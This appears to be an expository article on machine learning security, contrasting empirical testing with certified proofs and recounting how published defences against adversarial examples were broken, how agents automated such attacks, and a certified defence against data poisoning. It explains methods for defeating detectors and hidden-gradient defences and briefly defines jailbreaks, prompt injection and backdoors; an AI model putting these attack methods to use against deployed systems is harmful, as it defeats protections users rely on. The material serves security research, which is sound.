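# Empirical Testing and Theoretical Proof in Machine Learning Security

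## Why a security claim differs from a claim about typical behaviour

Machine learning security is the study of how attackers can make machine learning systems fail and how to prevent it. A machine learning system builds a model from examples, called training data, and applies it to new inputs to sort email, label photographs, answer questions or carry out tasks on a computer. Attackers can interfere during training or after deployment, and researchers have proposed defences for both stages. Researchers disagree about what would show that a defence works. One way is to attack the defended system and see whether the defence holds. The other is to prove, from a mathematical description of the system, that no attack of a stated kind can do more than a stated amount of harm.

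An attacker, in this field, is anyone who chooses inputs or data in order to make the system fail. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is able to change. For a spam filter it might run: the spammer wants junk mail to get through, knows how the filter works, and can reword a message but cannot touch the filter's training data. Without some such statement the word "secure" has no definite meaning, since nothing withstands an attacker who may simply swap the model for another one. Five kinds of attack come up again and again:

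- An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong.
- Data poisoning means adding or altering training data in order to damage the model that learns from it.
- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and can set off with a chosen trigger.
- A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse.
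- Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page, so that the model acts on them instead of on its user's request.

The evidence for an empirical defence is that known attacks fail against it. A certified defence has a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, the greatest harm that any attack within the threat model can cause. Researchers call the proven statement, together with its assumptions, a certificate.

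### Two claims about failure

Suppose a company has trained a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and wants to say something reassuring about its mistakes. It could say that few inputs drawn from a certain distribution fail, where the distribution describes how often each input turns up in ordinary use. Or it could say that no input an attacker can choose fails. With D for the distribution and A for the set of inputs that the threat model lets the attacker produce, the claims are:

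$$\text{typical behaviour:}\quad \Pr_{x \sim D}[x \text{ fails}] \le p$$

$$\text{security:}\quad \text{no } x \in A \text{ fails}$$

A single failing input in A makes the security claim false, however rarely that input comes up. The claim about typical behaviour is about an average, so a failure counts against it only in proportion to how often it comes up.

Random testing is good evidence about typical behaviour. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb from statistics, a tester who sees no failures in n independent tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one failure would exceed 95%.

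Now take a million tests, all clean. The rule puts the failure rate below three in a million. Suppose that the classifier does in fact fail on one small region of inputs, and that an ordinary input lands there with probability one in a billion. The chance that any of the million tests landed there is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^{6}} \approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1%. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the tester sees nothing wrong and reports a bound that is perfectly true. A 95% chance of hitting the region would take some three billion tests. Ordinary users have little to worry about either: a service with a million requests a day would run into the failure about once in three years.

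An attacker can choose inputs deliberately instead of drawing them at random from D. With access to the model, the attacker can measure how its output shifts as the input changes, move the input in the direction that brings an error closer, and repeat. This search does not depend on how often the failing region comes up in ordinary use. In seconds, an attacker can compute a photograph with a faint, exact pattern of pixel changes that a camera might never produce in the lifetime of the universe. Knowing that the failure rate under D is exactly one in a billion would not help the defender, because that rate does not measure how easily an attacker can find a failure. Testing more inputs drawn from D would only estimate the same rate more precisely.

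The same thing happens in ordinary software. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, observed that programs with many satisfied users often contain thousands of bugs. His explanation, in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), is that everyday use takes a system through very few of its possible states, while attackers try to drive it into the others.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

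*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) distinguishes testing from verification. Testing means running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, while verification means giving convincing reasons to believe that the system will behave correctly in a wide variety of circumstances. Machine learning practice has relied on testing, mostly with naturally occurring inputs. An engineer who finds k failing inputs this way knows that at least k exist. Security requires knowing that at most k exist, which a list of failures cannot establish, however long it is.

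The rule of three does produce an upper bound from tests, which looks like a contradiction. It is an upper bound on the failure rate under D, though, and it holds only while inputs keep arriving from D. For the worst-case loss the position is different. Write L(x) for the harm that an input x causes, x′ for an attack that somebody has found, and U for a bound that somebody has proved. Then

$$L(x') \;\le\; \max_{x \in A} L(x) \;\le\; U.$$

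The defender cares about the middle quantity. It is a maximum because, as Papernot (2018) explains in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, adversaries pick whichever available strategy benefits them most. A better attack raises the left-hand side, and a better proof lowers the right-hand side. A failed attack changes neither, so a defence that has survived a hundred attacks has the same upper bound it started with. Surviving them may still justify some confidence, but how much depends on how good the attacks were, which the inequality does not measure.

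Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Dijkstra said it at a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969. Buxton and Randell edited the proceedings, *Software Engineering Techniques* (1970), and a post to a system-safety mailing list, *CbyC and unit testing*, reproduces the exchange. Alan Perlis had just argued that a number of properly studied test cases would exhaust the problem, and that the difficulty was isolating the right ones. Anyone who relies on an empirical defence today makes a similar assumption about attacks, that testing against the right ones is enough.

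Dijkstra's example of a multiplication circuit shows why he thought the bet was a bad one. The circuit, in his university's computer, multiplied two 27-bit integers. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) calculates that there are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and that trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but people want every one to be right because nobody knows in advance which few will come up. When there is an attacker, the attacker does know, because they choose the inputs. Dijkstra concluded that no convincing demonstration is possible while the tester treats the circuit as a black box, so the argument has to use the circuit's internal structure. Proofs for certified defences similarly use the model's parameters or the way its training procedure operates.

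*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay titled after Dijkstra's remark, points out an exception. If a function has finitely many inputs and somebody tests them all, the tests amount to a proof. This is seldom possible in machine learning. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, which is tiny by modern standards, there are roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images with 256 shades per pixel.

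Testing a model with attacks is better than testing it with natural inputs, but it still doesn't prove that the model is secure. Goodfellow and Papernot give the example of a model that withstands the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that shifts every pixel by one small step in whichever direction increases the error. The same model may fail against slower attacks that use numerical optimisation to search for the best alteration. High accuracy under attack can also mean only that the researcher programmed the attack badly. Goodfellow and Papernot released CleverHans, a library of reference attacks, to address this problem. They overreach when they write that high accuracy against a CleverHans attack conclusively shows that a defence is strong, since by their own argument it shows only that the defence is strong against that attack.

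Researchers in other fields have made the same mistake. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audits 12 studies that derive encryption keys from biological material. Several of the studies presented passing results on a battery of randomness tests as evidence of cryptographic strength. These results show that an output looks random, but the security claim is that an attacker cannot reproduce it. The evidence fully supported none of the 24 security claims in the audit.

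Goodfellow and Papernot concluded that machine learning needed verification but that researchers so far knew only how to test. In the same year, Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang argued that defences against data poisoning need a bound on the worst-case loss. But Goodfellow and Papernot did not think verification was close. The tools of the time checked that a classifier's answer stayed constant in a small neighbourhood around one given input. Nobody can list all the inputs around which the answer should stay constant, and the neighbourhoods were somewhat arbitrary shapes, chosen because people agree that nothing inside them should change the answer. They also left open the possibility that no model can be both fully accurate and fully robust, in which case a verifier could not prove both properties for any model.

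### What the attacker knows

A bound on the worst-case loss depends on how much the attacker knows under the threat model. Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents can change at will. Auguste Kerckhoffs included this principle in his six rules for military ciphers in 1883, and Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system".

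Kerckhoffs's principle is that defenders should judge a system as though the attacker already had its design, though they need not publish it. They should assume this because many people handle a design, so sooner or later it leaks. Defenders can replace a leaked key in moments, but replacing a leaked design means inventing, testing and distributing a new one.

Papernot found that Kerckhoffs's principle applies equally well to machine learning, where hiding a model adds little security. An insider can leak the model, or someone who owns a device that runs it can reverse-engineer the software. Even an attacker who can only send queries can train a substitute model on the answers to carefully chosen ones. Different models tend to err on many of the same inputs, so an attack that works on the substitute often works on the original. Most machine learning defences also have no obvious counterpart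 to Kerckhoffs's key, a small secret that the owner could replace after a leak.

The attacker also moves second. A defender has to commit to a defence and deploy it, and the attacker can then study it at leisure, which Papernot notes makes the attacker's work much easier. Researchers therefore call an attack adaptive if it is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. Testing a new defence against attacks that predate it measures how the defence performs against attackers who don't know about it.

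### What a proof leaves open

Schneider (2011), in *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity*, gives the strictest version of the security claim, which is that a secure system must withstand every possible attack, including those its defender has never heard of. No observation could show that a system meets this standard. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, started from this fact in an argument that raises problems for both empirical testing and theoretical proof.

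Herley's *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) distinguishes systems to which nothing bad will happen from systems to which nothing bad can happen. Every system in the second group is also in the first, but the reverse is false because many things that can happen never do. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years with no apparent incident, although an attacker able to try every such password would find it. On this reading, Schneider's sentence is a definition of security, and it becomes a prediction about harm only with the added premise that attackers will try whatever is open to them. People usually defend that premise by pointing out that many computer attacks require few resources.

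Observation cannot confirm that a system is secure or that an event is impossible. A system that has gone years without a breach may still have a flaw that nobody has found, and an event that has never happened may still be possible. Herley agrees with Goodfellow and Papernot up to this point. He then turns to proofs, which have to start from assumptions about the attacker. Some assumptions limit what the attacker can do, such as the assumption that no attacker can solve a certain mathematical problem in reasonable time. If one of these is wrong, a successful attack will sooner or later reveal the mistake. Other assumptions give the attacker a capability, such as being able to obtain the file of scrambled passwords. If no attacker could ever do this, no observation will reveal that the assumption is wrong.

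A threat model in machine learning normally underestimates attackers in some ways and overestimates them in others. For example, a proof about data poisoning might assume that the attacker controls at most 3% of the training data and can read the rest. If real attackers control 10%, a successful attack may reveal the error. If they can never read the rest, the defender keeps up unnecessary protection against a capability attackers lack, and gets no sign of the mistake.

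Herley argues that a claim that some measure is necessary for security cannot be refuted. Refuting it would require a system that is known to be secure without the measure, and no system is known to be secure. The list of required measures can therefore grow as new attacks appear, but no evidence can shorten it. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. For 100 accounts with passwords of 40 random bits each, following this advice means remembering 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of π. A claim that a measure is sufficient is better because one successful attack refutes it.

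People who argue for certified defences need the claim that only a proof can establish an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This is a logical point about evidence, and Herley's argument does not refute it. But it is easy to slip from there into claiming that a system without a proof is insecure, in other words, that proof is necessary for security. If "insecure" means that harm will follow, no observation could ever count against this second claim.

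A year later, Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, challenged cryptographers who hold that proof is superior in kind. They quote Hugo Krawczyk, who argues that no measurement can show attacks to be infeasible, so a formal mathematical model is the only way. They also quote Victor Shoup, who wrote that provable security rules out all shortcuts, including ones nobody has imagined. Herley and van Oorschot agree with Krawczyk about measurement but reply that formal reasoning has the same limitation, because whether a proof's mathematical system adequately describes the real system that has to resist attack is an empirical question.

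Their best evidence concerns SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers broke a variant of it that already had a security proof, because the proof's model left out the different ways in which real implementations report errors. An attacker could send small pieces of encrypted text, watch how the receiving machine reacted, and extract a little information at a time. A milder case is DFC, a candidate cipher for the AES encryption standard that had a proof of resistance to some forms of attack. The *Status Report on the First Round* describes attacks on reduced versions of DFC that used methods from outside the proof's framework. DFC's designers agreed that a cipher of this type had to be sound without the component that the proof covered. In software verification, *The HACMS program* recounts that testers found faults in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, in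 places where the proof relied on assumptions.

These cases are a reason not to read a proof as a statement about everything an attacker might do. Proofs still have an advantage over tests, because in each case the proof's assumptions helped show where to look for the failure, and a record of passed tests does not. Papernot credits formal analysis with much of the improvement from the early versions of SSL and TLS, the protocols that encrypt web traffic, to TLS 1.3. Although Schneider's definition is strict, the laws Schneider hopes for relate a class of defences, a class of policies and a class of attacks, so each law specifies the attacks it covers. Schneider also cites an attack in which the intruder chills a computer's memory board to capture encryption keys. This makes room temperature an input to the machine, and few designers would have thought to include it in a threat model.

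### Security as a matter of cost

Another school treats security as a matter of degree. Lampson points out that hardly anything in daily life is absolutely secure. Houses are easy to break into, and forging a credit card takes little technology. Losses stay tolerable because the goods have limited value, locks deter casual intruders by making break-ins harder, and the police catch enough of the rest. Safe deposit boxes offer near-perfect protection, but people keep very few of their belongings in them because the boxes are expensive and inconvenient. A sensible owner compares the cost of protection with the risk of loss (the cost of recovering from a loss times its probability) and often accepts the risk.

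Papernot applies this idea to machine learning. Withholding a system's answer whenever its confidence is low makes an attack harder but does not prevent it, because the attacker can adapt to the threshold. A defence can also be pointless if the attacker has a cheap alternative. It makes little sense to design CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out programs, to defeat machine learning models when people will solve the puzzles in bulk for very little money.

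On this view, security can be measured, at least in principle, by the effort a break-in takes. Erland Jonsson and a colleague at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tried this in the 1990s by having students attack a computer system, according to a *Conference Report* on the COMPASS '96 meeting. The time to a breach appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. Under that distribution, about 14% of attempts would still be unsuccessful after eight hours. The distribution is also memoryless, so the chance of a breach in the next hour is the same however long the system has already held out.

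Lampson's bargain holds only under certain conditions, some of which Lampson states. It depends on punishing attackers, so mistakes matter more in national security, where no court can reach the attacker and the stakes are higher. It also requires organisations to know the important parameters. Lampson (2009) observed that they do not, that they cannot make good decisions without them, and that they tend to swing between too much security and too little. Computers also let one attacker strike millions of systems at once, so a method that was expensive to discover can cost little per victim.

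The estimate of the attacker's effort shares the weakness that Goodfellow and Papernot found in tests. A defender who wants to deter attackers needs to know that every attack takes at least a certain amount of effort. Experiments show only how much effort the easiest attack found so far takes, and the true minimum may be far lower. The estimate can drop sharply within an afternoon when somebody reads the description of a defence and designs an attack against it.

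## Image classifier defences that passed their own tests

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples. Most of these defences protected image classifiers, and their designers had tested them before publication.

The tests mostly use two collections of small pictures. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. The usual threat model is "white-box", meaning the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. The attacker may change every colour value in the image by up to r, the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change people barely notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test images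 that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A test can overestimate this share, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more of the images.

### Defensive distillation and the detectors

A neural network classifier computes a score for each category, and a final function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Attackers use the network's gradient, which describes how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output.

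*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed a defence that trains two networks. The first is trained normally, except that its scores are divided by a temperature T before the softmax. Its output probabilities then replace the labels on the training images, so a digit might be labelled 80% seven and 20% one. The second network is trained on these labels at the same temperature, and T is set back to 1 when it is used. On one network, this cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the drop to distillation having shrunk the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

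That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the original attack had failed. A network that trains with its scores divided by 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. By one measure, their average size rose from 5.8 to 482. The attack used these raw scores and treated equal changes as equally important, even though moving a score from −100 to −90 does not affect the answer and moving one from 10 to 0 may reverse it. Larger scores made this flaw much worse. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again, took the gradient after the softmax instead of before it, and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. The success rate rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with about 36 pixels changed per image, which showed that distillation had disrupted one attack's calculations without removing the adversarial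 examples.

Other groups tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. One, which uses the network's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples that simple attacks produced. When an attacker who didn't know about the detector used a stronger attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. For an attacker who did know, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an eleventh category and searched for images that the combined system would place in a wrong category among the first ten. This defeated the detector completely, and the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

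Another detector relied on a real statistical difference between natural and adversarial MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the image, where pixels in natural digits are almost always exactly zero and the attacks had made small changes. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged. The difference also disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border.

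A third detector still caught 60% of the examples in Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it. They traced the problem to their own formula, whose values varied too widely for the search to work, and replaced it. If they had stopped at the first attempt, the detector would have appeared to withstand an adaptive attack. Against a fully informed attacker using the right formulas, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combined detectors were not significantly harder to beat than their individual components.

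### Projected gradient descent and hidden gradients

By 2018 most designers tested their defences against attacks that take many small steps. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works as follows:

1. Start from a random image within distance r of the original.
2. Compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
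3. Move every pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than r from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step, anywhere from ten to several thousand times.

With L for the loss and y for the correct label, one round is

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_r\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big).$$

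A common choice on CIFAR-10 is α = 2/255. A pixel can then move from its original value to the limit in four steps, and the attack can use the remaining steps to change direction as the gradient changes.

PGD uses only the slope at the current image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how easily this goes wrong. Rounding an undefended network's output scores very finely makes them constant over tiny regions, with jumps between regions, so the gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. PGD then has no direction to move in and fails, and the measured robust accuracy is high. But the network's answers have hardly changed, and practically every adversarial example that worked before still works. An attacker can find these examples by comparing the scores at points a little further apart.

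Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018. These were the defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, the name that Athalye and colleagues gave to gradients that a defence's design makes useless to an attacker. They found three causes and a way around each:

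- Shattered gradients come from operations with no usable slope, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real operation to get the model's output, but computes the gradient as if a similar smooth operation had taken its place. If the operation barely changes the image, the attacker can calculate as if it were not there.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network, so that the slope differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
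- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long loops of computation. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, for which the gradient is well behaved.

These techniques broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. One of the six resized each image at random and padded it with a random border. Averaging the gradient over many random choices broke this defence, although its designers had dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible".

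Sometimes the designers' own results suggested that their tests were faulty. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In one of its designers' tests, the model kept 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access, but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different model. Extra knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, so the full-access attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a faulty attack, though they warn that these may not catch every case. The signs can include a one-step attack doing better than one with many steps, random guessing finding errors that the gradient attack misses, allowing larger changes without making the attack more successful, or an attack sometimes failing even with no limit on the changes.

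They also advised designers to state the threat model and make a specific claim, such as 90% accuracy at r = 0.031 against an attacker with full access. Designers should not artificially limit the attacker's computing time, and should finish with an adaptive attack on the final version of the defence. If they run several attacks, they should count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Carlini, Athalye and others expanded on such advice in a 2019 guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

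### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke every one using existing techniques. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

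One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to hide gradients. In each layer it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, so the loss jumps abruptly and the gradient at any one point is little use to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step.

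| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy after the later attack | Attack by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" images before classifying them | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
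| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Two rows of the table combine another defence with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images. Both combinations did worse than adversarial training alone, which leaves CIFAR-10 models with nearly 50% accuracy under attack. This is probably because the added defence also weakened the attack used in training, so the model was trained on easy examples.

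Another defence rejected images whose scores changed too much when it added random noise, and its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because they produce images with unusually high confidence or right at the edge of a category. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until its scores, with and without noise, matched those of an ordinary image from another category. The detector flagged none of the altered images, though it flagged some ordinary ones. A further defence appeared strong because of a step that computed log(exp(y)). Mathematically this returns y unchanged, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable, and attacks succeeded once the step was removed.

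The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many published defences fail. The 2018 study comes closer to such an estimate because it covered every defence of the type it examined at one conference. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same pattern among language model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

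### Adversarial training, the defence that held

Two of the nine defences from ICLR 2018 did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their claims. One was adversarial training in the form proposed by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The other was a close relative with much lower accuracy. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of training as

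$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and δ for the attacker's change to the image x. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change within the radius. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing parameters that keep the resulting loss low on average. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and repeats.

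If the trainer could compute the inner maximum exactly, a small enough value for an image would be a certificate that no allowed change to that image could fool the model. But PGD finds a large value of the loss that may not be the largest, so training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem justifies the parameter updates when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact, but neither condition holds here.

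Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They did not prove this, and they acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist.

Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and 45.8% under twenty. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack the following year, so the original 45.8% had not been inflated.

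Researchers now usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. The attacks need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the nearest point at which the answer changes, and one searches at random without using gradients, so it can still work when a defence hides them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its rules exclude models that randomise their answers, models whose gradients are generally zero and models that run an optimisation loop on each input, because these features make an automatic attack unreliable.

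*Auto-ART* (2026) used ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at a radius of 8/255. The least and most robust models were both adversarially trained. The most robust dates from 2023, so its score should not be taken as the method's limit. Measured robustness also depends on the quality of the attack software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports a comparison of 102 attacks in which APGD, the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack, was close to optimal in one software library and far weaker in another. The same model would therefore appear more robust if tested with the second library.

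Researchers have publicly attacked adversarially trained models for years, and the measured robustness of these models has barely changed. This is good evidence that the measurements do not depend on hidden gradients or carelessly designed attacks, and that a much better attack is hard to find with known methods. It does not establish an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

Even if the figure were exact, it would not show that the model is secure. Robust accuracy takes the worst case over changes to each image but averages over the images. At 70.69%, an attacker can still fool the model on about 29% of images, and an attacker who can choose the starting photograph will choose one of those. The figure also applies to only one radius and one measure of distance. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against attacks that restrict the change to each pixel gives only limited protection against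 attacks whose changes are measured in another way.

### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Five years later, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code, could carry out such attacks. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations from 46 papers to run. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and it broke the defence if it reduced accuracy to less than half of that on unaltered images.

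The best agent on real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defences and 13 of the 24 course exercises. The agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but 6 of the real defences. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. The agents worked without human help, but people had divided the task into four steps, and general-purpose coding agents without this structure broke nothing.

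Most failures happened before the agents could mount a proper attack. The best agent got 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could attack and obtained gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow, largely because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacked. Surviving for this reason is not evidence of robustness. Obfuscated gradients stopped some attacks, and the best agent never found the right fix for them. Carlini and colleagues also caution that they may have run simplified or badly tuned versions of some defences, so a break in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence can be broken.

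The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published later in 2025, reports that several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences. Today's agents can probably do better than these 2025 models. Agents have also begun to devise attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help developed attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

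Until recently, an adaptive attack took an expert's time, and many defences went unbroken because no expert had tried to break them. If an attempt costs a few dollars, designers can run hundreds before they publish, which is a much harder test for a defence to pass. Attackers can pay for the same attempts, so deploying a defence that nobody has tested this way is riskier than it used to be.

### The canary audit

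Robust accuracy is an average, so it can hide images that are much easier to attack than the rest. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tried to expose such weak spots in adversarially trained models. They borrowed the idea from audits of privacy proofs, in which testers plant unusual records in the training data. Their canaries are deliberately mislabelled training images.

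To choose them, Jung and Szyller first trained a reference model on the correct labels. For each image they took the margin m(x), the gap between the score of the correct category and that of the runner-up, and estimated how small an attacker could make it:

$$s(x) = m(x) - r\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1.$$

They took the images with the lowest estimates, gave each the runner-up's label, and trained a new model. If the new model had learned the wrong label for one of these canaries, they ran 20 steps of PGD to try to restore the correct label.

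With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set (500 images) used as canaries, ordinary attacks succeeded on 36.82% of the test images that the model classified correctly. The model learned 337 of the canaries (67.40%), and the audit succeeded on 307 of those (91.10%). Half the usual radius was enough for 61.13% of the learned canaries.

The two percentages measure different things. An ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, and the audit does the reverse. The model was trained on thousands of correctly labelled pictures of cats, and a canary requires it to make an exception for one particular cat. A small change unsurprisingly undoes that exception, but this is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could get an ordinary cat misclassified.

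Jung and Szyller's comparisons support this reading. When they chose the canaries at random and gave them the runner-up's label, the audit still recovered 85.07% of those the model learned. When the labels were random too, it recovered 80%, but the model had learned only 15 canaries. Much of the high recovery rate therefore seems to come from the mislabelling, and less of it from the search for weak images. All the experiments used a single random seed, so they don't show how much the percentages would vary between training runs.

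Jung and Szyller show that models with similar robust accuracy can differ in ways that the average does not show. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy, had an ordinary attack success rate of 38.65%, close to that of the standard method, but a canary recovery rate of only 64.29%. Part of the gap may arise because the TRADES model learned 98% of its canaries, so the audit did not compare the same images.

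None of these results contradicts a claim about adversarial training, since a robust accuracy of 51% allows for failures on the other 49% of images. A certificate, however, covers a particular image, so one successful attack inside the certified radius would refute it. Jung and Szyller also ran the audit on two certified defences. The canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images, and some had a radius of zero, but no attack succeeded within a positive certified radius.

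## Bounding every data poisoning attack on a filtered linear classifier

Many machine learning systems learn from data that their users supply, so an attacker may need only a user account to add examples to the training set. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) bounded the damage from every possible set of added examples for one family of defences, in which the defender removes outliers from the training data and then fits a linear classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the input by whether the total is positive or negative. The bound depends on some approximations. The same calculation also produces an attack that often does nearly as much damage as the bound allows.

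### The game and the filters

The threat model is a game with three moves:

1. The defender collects n clean training points from the distribution that the system will face in use.
2. The attacker looks at these points and adds qn points of their own, with any features and labels they like.
3. The defender trains on the mixture without knowing which points came from the attacker. The attacker's score is the average loss of the resulting model on new, clean inputs.

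The poisoned fraction q is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, so with 1,000 clean points and q = 0.3, the attacker adds 300. The attacker knows the defender's whole algorithm, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, but cannot edit or delete existing points, because that would normally require breaking into the system first. The attacker aims to make the model worse in general, as in a denial-of-service attack, rather than change its prediction on one chosen input.

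A defender who trains on everything has no protection at all, since in some cases a single poisoned point can change the model arbitrarily. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore studied defenders who filter the data first. Their two filters both use the class centres, the average positions of the points with each label. The sphere filter keeps a point if it lies within a certain distance of its own class centre. The slab filter measures positions along the line through the two centres and keeps a point if it is close enough to its own centre in that one direction. With labels y = +1 and −1, centres μ and thresholds t and s, the filters admit the sets

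$$F_{\text{sphere}} = \{(x,y) : \|x-\mu_y\|_2 \le t_y\}, \qquad F_{\text{slab}} = \{(x,y) : |\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y\}.$$

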